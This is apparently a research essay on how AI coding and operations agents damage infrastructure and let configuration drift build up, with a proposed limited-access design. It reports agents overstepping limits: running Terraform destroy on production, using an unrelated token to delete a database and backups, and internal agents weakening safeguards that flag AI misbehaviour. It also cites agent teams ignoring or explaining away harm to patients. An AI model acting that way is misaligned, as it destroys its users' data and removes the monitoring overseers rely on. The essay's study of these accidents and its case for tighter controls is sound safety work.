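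The two accounts of the December event can both be true. An overly broad role let the agent delete the environment and, if the employees are right, the agent chose to do so. The interruption required both. Amazon commented only on the role and didn't say whether Kiro made the change, or whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted a working environment to fix whatever was wrong. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the role. The employees were anonymous, and outsiders can't check what they saw.

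A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over Amazon's retail website. The Financial Times reported on an internal briefing note that described a trend of incidents with a large blast radius and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI.

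"Assisted" can mean anything from an agent applying a change itself to an engineer asking a chatbot a question beforehand. If the note's author counted all of these and Amazon's spokespeople counted only code that a model wrote, they could both be describing the same incidents accurately. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about how often AI causes outages at Amazon. The note does show that some people inside the company thought the problem was serious enough to put in writing.

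### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The most detailed first-hand account comes from Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club courses on data engineering and writes as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS with the help of Claude Code. Things happened in this order:

1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised keeping them separate.
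2. The agent ran plan and apply on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of existing infrastructure and began creating everything again.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run partway and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
4. While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
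5. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the real course platform, replaced the new one.
6. The agent stopped deleting duplicates one at a time and ran Terraform's destroy command, which removes everything in the state file. It explained that this would be "cleaner and simpler".

The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers, along with the automatic backups Grigorev relied on. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, and the support staff found a backup that wasn't visible to customers. Grigorev had the data back 24 hours after the deletion.

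The agent's explanation at step 6 would have been reasonable at step 3, when Terraform's state file listed little besides the duplicates Terraform had created. But the file changed at step 5, and neither Grigorev nor the agent reconsidered the plan. The same kind of mistake occurred in AWS's October 2025 outage, when the slow program relied on a check that was no longer valid.

Grigorev took the blame, stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reads every plan. The state file is now in shared storage, and both Terraform and AWS block deletion of the database until someone turns the protection off. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. The nightly test is probably the most valuable change, since it protects against mistakes by people as well as agents.

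### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database. The hosting company, Railway, kept the database's backups in the same place, so the deletion erased them too.

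Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the account. The deletion took a single request and needed no one's approval. Railway later recovered the data.

Here are the four accidents side by side:

| Case | First small step | Permission inherited | Check absent | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building and running an application on one database | Write access to live data | Separation of development from production | Production records wiped | Rollback feature |
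| Cost Explorer | Letting an agent make a change, by the newspaper's account | An engineer's overly broad role | Second person's approval | One service down in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | Service restored, then peer review added |
| DataTalks.Club | Sharing one Terraform setup to save a few dollars | Full control of the AWS account's infrastructure | Reading the destroy plan | Production systems and visible backups deleted | Hidden backup, after 24 hours |
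| PocketOS | Saving a token in a file | Full control of the hosting account | Confirmation before deletion | Database and backups deleted | Hosting company recovered the data |

### Later cases

Similar reports have continued, with fewer first-hand details. In July 2026 a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), said that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* that the agent had access to the production server. If these reports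 are right, stronger models haven't ended this kind of accident, but the reports can't show whether it has become rarer per agent.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an incident report of 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI systems. This kind of change is harder to notice than a deleted database, which is obvious within minutes, because it causes no errors and reduces the monitoring that might have raised an alarm.

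### The last command and what came before it

Most of these accidents ended with one destructive command, which a limit on such commands would have stopped. They are poor examples of many harmless changes adding up, because an agent with full control of an account can delete the database on its first day, regardless of how many changes came before.

Several of them nevertheless depended on shortcuts that people had taken earlier. At DataTalks.Club, one Terraform setup served two projects, the state file was on a single computer, nobody had tested the backups, and the database had no protection against deletion. Grigorev had also got used to letting the agent run plan and apply. None of this had caused trouble before 26 February. Changing almost any one of them would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

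- With a separate setup for the new website, the agent would have had no reason to open the course platform's state file.
- With the state file in shared storage, Terraform would have created no duplicates to clean up.
- With deletion protection, AWS would have refused to delete the database.
- With a tested backup outside Terraform, the platform might have been back within an hour or two.

This has the same structure as the five changes that exposed the shop's orders. An attacker had to find the path to those orders, but the agent at DataTalks.Club followed a similar path to its end while doing what Grigorev had asked. PocketOS's token is a simpler example. It was ordinary permission creep, and it had done no harm while it sat in the file.

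Before agents, a shortcut like this might have caused no harm for years. An engineer who finds a token for managing web addresses will probably not try it on a storage volume, and one cleaning up duplicates would probably hesitate if the list included the production database. The agents in these two cases tried whatever would complete the task. How much this matters depends on how often agents come across such shortcuts, which nobody has measured.

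The benchmarks are better evidence of small changes building up than the accidents are. When an Incident-Arena agent repairs a service and also alters an unrelated setting, the service may run well for months with the extra change in place. The test programs caught these changes by checking them against a list, written in advance, of what the agent could touch. Few organisations have such a list for every incident. Each test starts from a fresh system, so the benchmarks don't show what a system looks like after an agent has repaired it a hundred times. SRE-Marathon keeps one system running through about 60 faults, but for only an hour and a half.

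### What collections of incidents leave out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents are dangerous. Every case could still be accurate, and the collection is useful for learning how accidents happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

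No public count exists of the actions agents took without incident, so the rate of damaging actions can't be calculated. If agents made a million changes to infrastructure over the same period, 188 damaging ones would be about one in 5,300, but if they made a billion, it would be one in 5.3 million. The UK's financial regulator could calculate that 1.6% of firms' technology changes caused an incident because it collected the number of both changes and incidents.

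The public cases are also unrepresentative. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each chose to write about their incidents, and the Cost Explorer story came out because employees spoke to a newspaper. A company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Any collection of cases therefore undercounts accidents, but it also undercounts uneventful actions, probably by a much larger factor.

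Sudden losses are also more likely than delayed harm to be recorded as agent incidents. Someone whose database vanishes while an agent is running knows at once what to blame. If an agent widened a firewall rule in March and an attacker used it the following year, investigators would probably record a misconfigured firewall. They might never learn that an agent made the change, especially if it used an engineer's credentials, because the audit log would show only the engineer's name.

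## What this record predicts for agents given routine operations access

Collections of incidents can't show how agents affect a system over months of ordinary work, such as renewing certificates, adding accounts and closing firewall rules. People, scripts and controllers have done that work for decades, and their record suggests five predictions:

1. Failures caused by interactions between changes will grow faster than the number of changes.
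2. Where agents work through code, declared-state decay will replace divergence drift, and drift detectors will stay quiet.
3. Agents working at the same time will act on out-of-date observations, as controllers do.
4. Reviewers will approve more changes and read less of each one.
5. Agents will also reduce drift, because recording changes, cleaning up and re-checking will become cheap.

Nobody has yet published what happens to a system over several months when agents have standing access to it. The available evidence comes from related settings and is mixed.

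### More changes, more interactions

Doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could clash. If agents make changes much faster than people did, failures caused by combinations of changes should become a larger share of all failures.

That reasoning would be too pessimistic if agents mostly worked on parts that don't affect one another, or promptly removed temporary changes. Gu and colleagues also found few clashes between controllers, though their sample probably understates how common they are.

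An organisation could test the prediction by recording whether each failure was caused by one change or a combination of changes. If the number of changes doubled and failures caused by combinations no more than doubled, the prediction would be wrong.

### The patching surge of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 many organisations had to install far more security fixes than usual because AI models were finding flaws quickly. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026). *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026) puts the November figure at 1,093 and the year's total at more than 5,100.

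Seven large organisations then had outages within a week. United Airlines and Marriott gave no specific cause. The table shows what is public about the other five, mostly from ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) and Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). It lists two dates for Microsoft because the trouble began with routine traffic rerouting on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), and customers began losing email access the next day.

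| Organisation | Date in November | Cause given | Did a security patch cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11–12 | Defect in a July update | No sign of it |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 | Replacing copper cable with fibre flooded an older system with data | No sign of it |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | "Software bug" | Bank executives reportedly blame patches |
| Apple | 17 | An internal update | Unknown |
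| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

The NSA case has the clearest link to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to come back up after staff patched a flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) quotes the agency's own statement, which mentions only maintenance. Both accounts can be true if the maintenance consisted of installing patches, though the statement's words "scheduled" and "routine" don't suggest a rush. The evidence about banks is weaker. Stanciuc relays a newspaper report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives had told members of Congress about rushed patches.

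The companies and the government found no evidence that the outages shared a cause. Clayton told lawmakers that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". This is consistent with the claim about patching, because if every organisation makes more changes, the number of unrelated outages can rise.

It isn't clear that the number rose, because nobody has published how many such outages happen in a normal week. If the average were three, a week with seven or more would occur by chance almost twice a year, but if it were one, such a week would occur only about once in 230 years.

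The number of fixes is also a poor measure of the number of changes. Microsoft's customers receive the fixes in a monthly update, so 1,400 fixes are closer to one large change than to 1,400 small ones. Going from 170 fixes to 1,400 multiplies the possible pairs of fixes by 68, but accounts of that autumn describe a handful of large outages, not a 68-fold rise in failed updates. Microsoft may catch most bad combinations in testing, and many of the fixes are for unrelated products.

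The surge is therefore reasonable evidence that urgent patching can cause outages, but it provides almost no evidence about how fast failures grow. It also wasn't a test of agents, and Microsoft said AI and agents didn't cause its outage. More evidence may come soon, since Clayton expects further disruptions from upgrades (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

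### Why drift detectors may stay quiet

Suppose the shop's engineers used to make ten console changes a month, and an agent now makes the same changes through the files. The drift detector's alerts fall from ten a month to almost none. If the agent also leaves behind two temporary exceptions a month, the shop will have 24 needless openings after a year. The detector won't report them because they will all be in the files, so anyone who watches only the alerts will conclude that security has improved.

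Agents change infrastructure code far more often than they did in early 2025, and based on Barrak and colleagues' figures, some may widen permissions more often than people do. But no published study has tracked a single organisation before and after it gave agents routine operations access.

Many agents don't make their changes through code. The operations agents from AWS and Microsoft can change running resources directly, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database that way. Where agents work like this, divergence drift should increase, and detectors should flag more of it.

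The prediction would be wrong if an organisation moved its agents' work into code and, a year later, a separate check of the whole configuration found no more unnecessary access than before.

### Agents acting on old information

A controller may read a setting and write a new value within a second, while an agent may spend ten minutes reasoning between the two steps. Suppose other agents make twelve changes an hour, at random times, to the settings that the agent has read. The chance that at least one change lands between the read and the write is about 0.3% for a one-second gap and 86% for a ten-minute gap.

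*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty version of its program and restore the correct version. Agent B had to prepare a canary copy of one of those services for a later release.

1. A listed the services. The canary copy didn't exist yet.
2. B read which version the service was running, which was still the faulty one.
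3. B created the copy with the faulty version.
4. A repaired the services on its list.

Both agents reported success. The faulty copy caused no errors because it wasn't due to receive traffic until the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That seems too generous to A, whose final check listed the new copy. A decided that the copy was outside the incident, but a more careful agent might have reported it.

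Across ten pairs of tasks, uncoordinated agents reached an acceptable result in only 13% of trials. The researchers designed the pairs to conflict, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents clash in ordinary work.

*Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in systems of several agents, recommends adapting the methods databases use. Without adaptation, locks and retries work poorly because agents are slow and read so much. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, two agents using locks finished only 4% faster than when they ran one after the other. Making an agent start again after a conflict was 7% slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. With their own method, an agent gets a warning when something it has read changes and can repair the affected part of its work. Agents finished 1.4 times as fast this way as when they took turns,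 but in five of 100 trials an agent wrongly dismissed the warning.

Any such method depends on knowing what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a tool that infers this from agents' web requests. Lyu and colleagues report that, on a set of coding tasks, 74% of reads didn't appear in those requests.

A team could test the prediction by running the same routine jobs both in parallel and one at a time, without locks or warnings. If the parallel runs failed no more often than the others, outdated information would not be a serious problem at that pace of work.

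### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Agent A's decision to ignore the faulty copy resembles what Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, call diffusion of responsibility. They gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

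The teams gave up more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the others. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on a different job, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

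Team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program. When they saw it harming patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news job, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one model.

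Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably, including having agents review one another's work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems, and giving them a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to edit any file. On the sepsis job, this raised the average score 32 points above the ordinary team's.

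All five models were from Anthropic, and the teams were building software, not running it. In operations, an agent that may edit anything would also have the widest access. It would probably be safer to let the responsible agent or person stop and reverse changes but not make new ones.

### Approving more and reading less

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that in June 2025 set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment doubled.

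If those figures share a baseline, reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests in total (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39), but the number without a reviewer's comment quadrupled (0.79 × 3.1 ÷ 0.61).

The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But people reverse changes when they notice harm, and an overly broad permission could go unnoticed for years.

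Studies of public projects conflict on how often agents' changes are reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a separate rate for each project to keep a few huge projects from dominating. By that measure, the share of agents' changes merged without review fell from more than half to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's changes. Some reviewers may look harder at agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

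The prediction therefore looks strongest for companies under pressure to produce more, and much weaker for open-source projects that can ignore proposals. A company could test it by having someone add known faults to a few agent proposals each month and blocking any of those proposals that reviewers approve. If reviewers caught the same share of the faults after the number of proposals tripled, the prediction would be wrong.

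### How agents could reduce drift

An agent can do the tidying up that people put off, and can do it every night for very little money. In one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, agents worked through 71 diagnosis and repair tasks on a trial cluster for $0.64, or about one cent each. At that price, checking all 2,983 rules of the Munich university firewall would cost about $27. Judging whether a rule is still needed may take more work than those tasks, but even at a hundred times the price it would probably cost less than an engineer's time.

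The best direct evidence that agents can do this work is Yang and colleagues' tool NSync, which correctly copied changes back into the code in four out of five attempts. But agents in Barrak and colleagues' matched pairs introduced more than twice as many sustainability smells as they removed. Those agents were doing other jobs, though, and nobody had asked them to clean up.

The prediction would be wrong if teams that ran such clean-ups for six months had as many expired exceptions and unrecorded changes as similar teams that didn't.

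### Where the comparison fails

An agent can read the whole configuration before every change, which no human reviewer has time to do. If an agent had read all the shop's files before approving the fifth change, it might have found the path to the customers' orders. If agents did this reliably, interaction failures and declared-state decay could become rarer than they are with people. Agents would still miss unwritten rules and conditions that don't appear in the files, such as peak load.

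Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, unlike people on a team, so the pair arithmetic would understate the risk of many systems failing together. Replacing the model also changes every agent's behaviour at once, so an organisation should release a new model in stages, like any other change.

An agent may also find a way around an obstacle that would simply have stopped a script.

### An access design for one routine job

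Closing unused firewall rules would be a good first job for an agent. People put it off, and a mistake usually breaks a connection that someone can restore. Suppose the shop has grown, and its firewalls contain 300 allow rules that may be unused. The access could look like this:

```
cleanup_agent:
  read:    firewall rules, traffic logs, configuration files
  propose: disable one rule
  apply:   nothing

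apply_program:
  disable: rules in approved proposals, at most 5 a day
  restore: rules it has disabled
  delete:  rules disabled for 13 months
```

For the first month, the agent only reads. It lists each rule with the date of the last matching traffic, the person who requested it and any program that might need it. If the logs cover less than a year, the agent should mark a rule with no matching traffic as "unknown" instead of "unused", because some jobs, like the January tax program, run only once a year.

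The agent then proposes edits to the files. A fixed program runs Terraform's plan command and rejects any plan that does more than disable the named rule. A person reads the plans that pass. Just before applying an approved plan, the program checks that nobody has changed the rule in the meantime.

The apply program, not the agent, holds the credentials that make the change. That program can't create new rules, so even a badly mistaken agent couldn't use it to open a port. The agent also reads under its own name rather than an engineer's, so the logs show which actions were the agent's.

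Disabling a rule takes it out of force but keeps its text, so if a job that runs once a year fails without the rule, someone can restore it in a minute. Lyu and colleagues built a similar protection into their tools. Before making a change, each tool saves whatever it will need to undo it.

The daily limit makes mistakes easier to trace. Yeboah-Duako and Datta broke one function in 31 when they trimmed permissions. At that rate, disabling all 300 rules at once would break about ten connections. Disabling five a day would break one about every six days, and if it failed immediately, only that day's five rules could be responsible. The program should also work on one system at a time and stop when errors rise. Otherwise the agent might respond to its own mistake with more changes, a danger an engineer describes in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

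Every night, software that doesn't use the same model checks the whole configuration. It tests that customers can reach the website and that no path leads from the internet to the orders, and compares the current rules with January's. One named person receives the results and can stop the clean-up.

### The case against such limits

At five rules a day, the clean-up takes 60 working days, whereas an engineer with full rights might finish in a week. The average rule stays open for about 30 working days, during which an attacker could use it. For an urgent security patch, a delay like that could do more harm than the agent's mistakes.

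Many engineers work under no such limits. They hold broad roles, delete things without a second person's approval and have caused serious outages. Limiting only agents could therefore push work back to people who make more mistakes. Engineers may also respond to strict limits by lending an agent their own credentials, which would remove every protection.

Restricted agents can work faster than unrestricted ones. Lyu and colleagues compared an agent that could run any command with one limited to tools that declared their changes in advance and could undo them. The restricted agent completed 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for the other, and took 20% less time. However, much of the gain came from the agent using the list of tools as a reminder of what to check, rather than from the restrictions themselves.

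A reasonable compromise is to apply the undo step and the nightly check to people too, and to relax the agent's other limits as evidence builds up. If the agent disables *n* rules without breaking anything, its failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or below 1% after 300 successes. This estimate covers only disabling rules and only failures that someone would notice, so it wouldn't justify letting the agent add rules.

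### An experiment that would measure accumulation

To measure how changes accumulate, researchers would have to leave a system running for months without resetting it, which existing benchmarks don't do. They could set up identical copies of a realistic application and send each one the same stream of requests, ten per working day for six months. Some requests would be temporary, some would conflict, and a few would together open a path to protected data, as in the shop.

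Engineers would run one group of copies, agents with broad access would run a second, and agents under limits like those above would run a third. Every week, programs that the operators couldn't see would count needless permissions, broken invariants, and differences between each copy and its code. Once a month, the researchers would raise the load to the level of a yearly peak and switch off a server to expose latent defects. At the end, they would try to rebuild each copy from its code.

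Six months would include about 1,300 requests. If each took an agent ten minutes, the agents' runs would take about nine days of computing. The engineers' group would need the full six months, partly because the experiment has to measure forgetting.

Running some agent groups at two and four times the pace would test whether interaction failures grow faster than the number of changes. The table assumes ten copies at each pace and, for illustration only, the earlier rate of one harmful pair in a million.

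| Changes per copy | Expected failures if they grow with pairs | Expected failures if they grow with changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 8 | 8 |
| 2,600 | 34 | 17 |
| 5,200 | 135 | 34 |

The difference at the fastest pace would be too large to attribute to chance. But if the true rate were a hundred times lower, even the fastest group would have only one or two such failures, and the researchers would need hundreds of copies.

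Real companies could provide weaker evidence sooner. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Researchers could apply the same method to teams that give agents operations access at different times, counting needless permissions and broken invariants instead of pull requests. The teams would have to start recording those counts before giving agents access.
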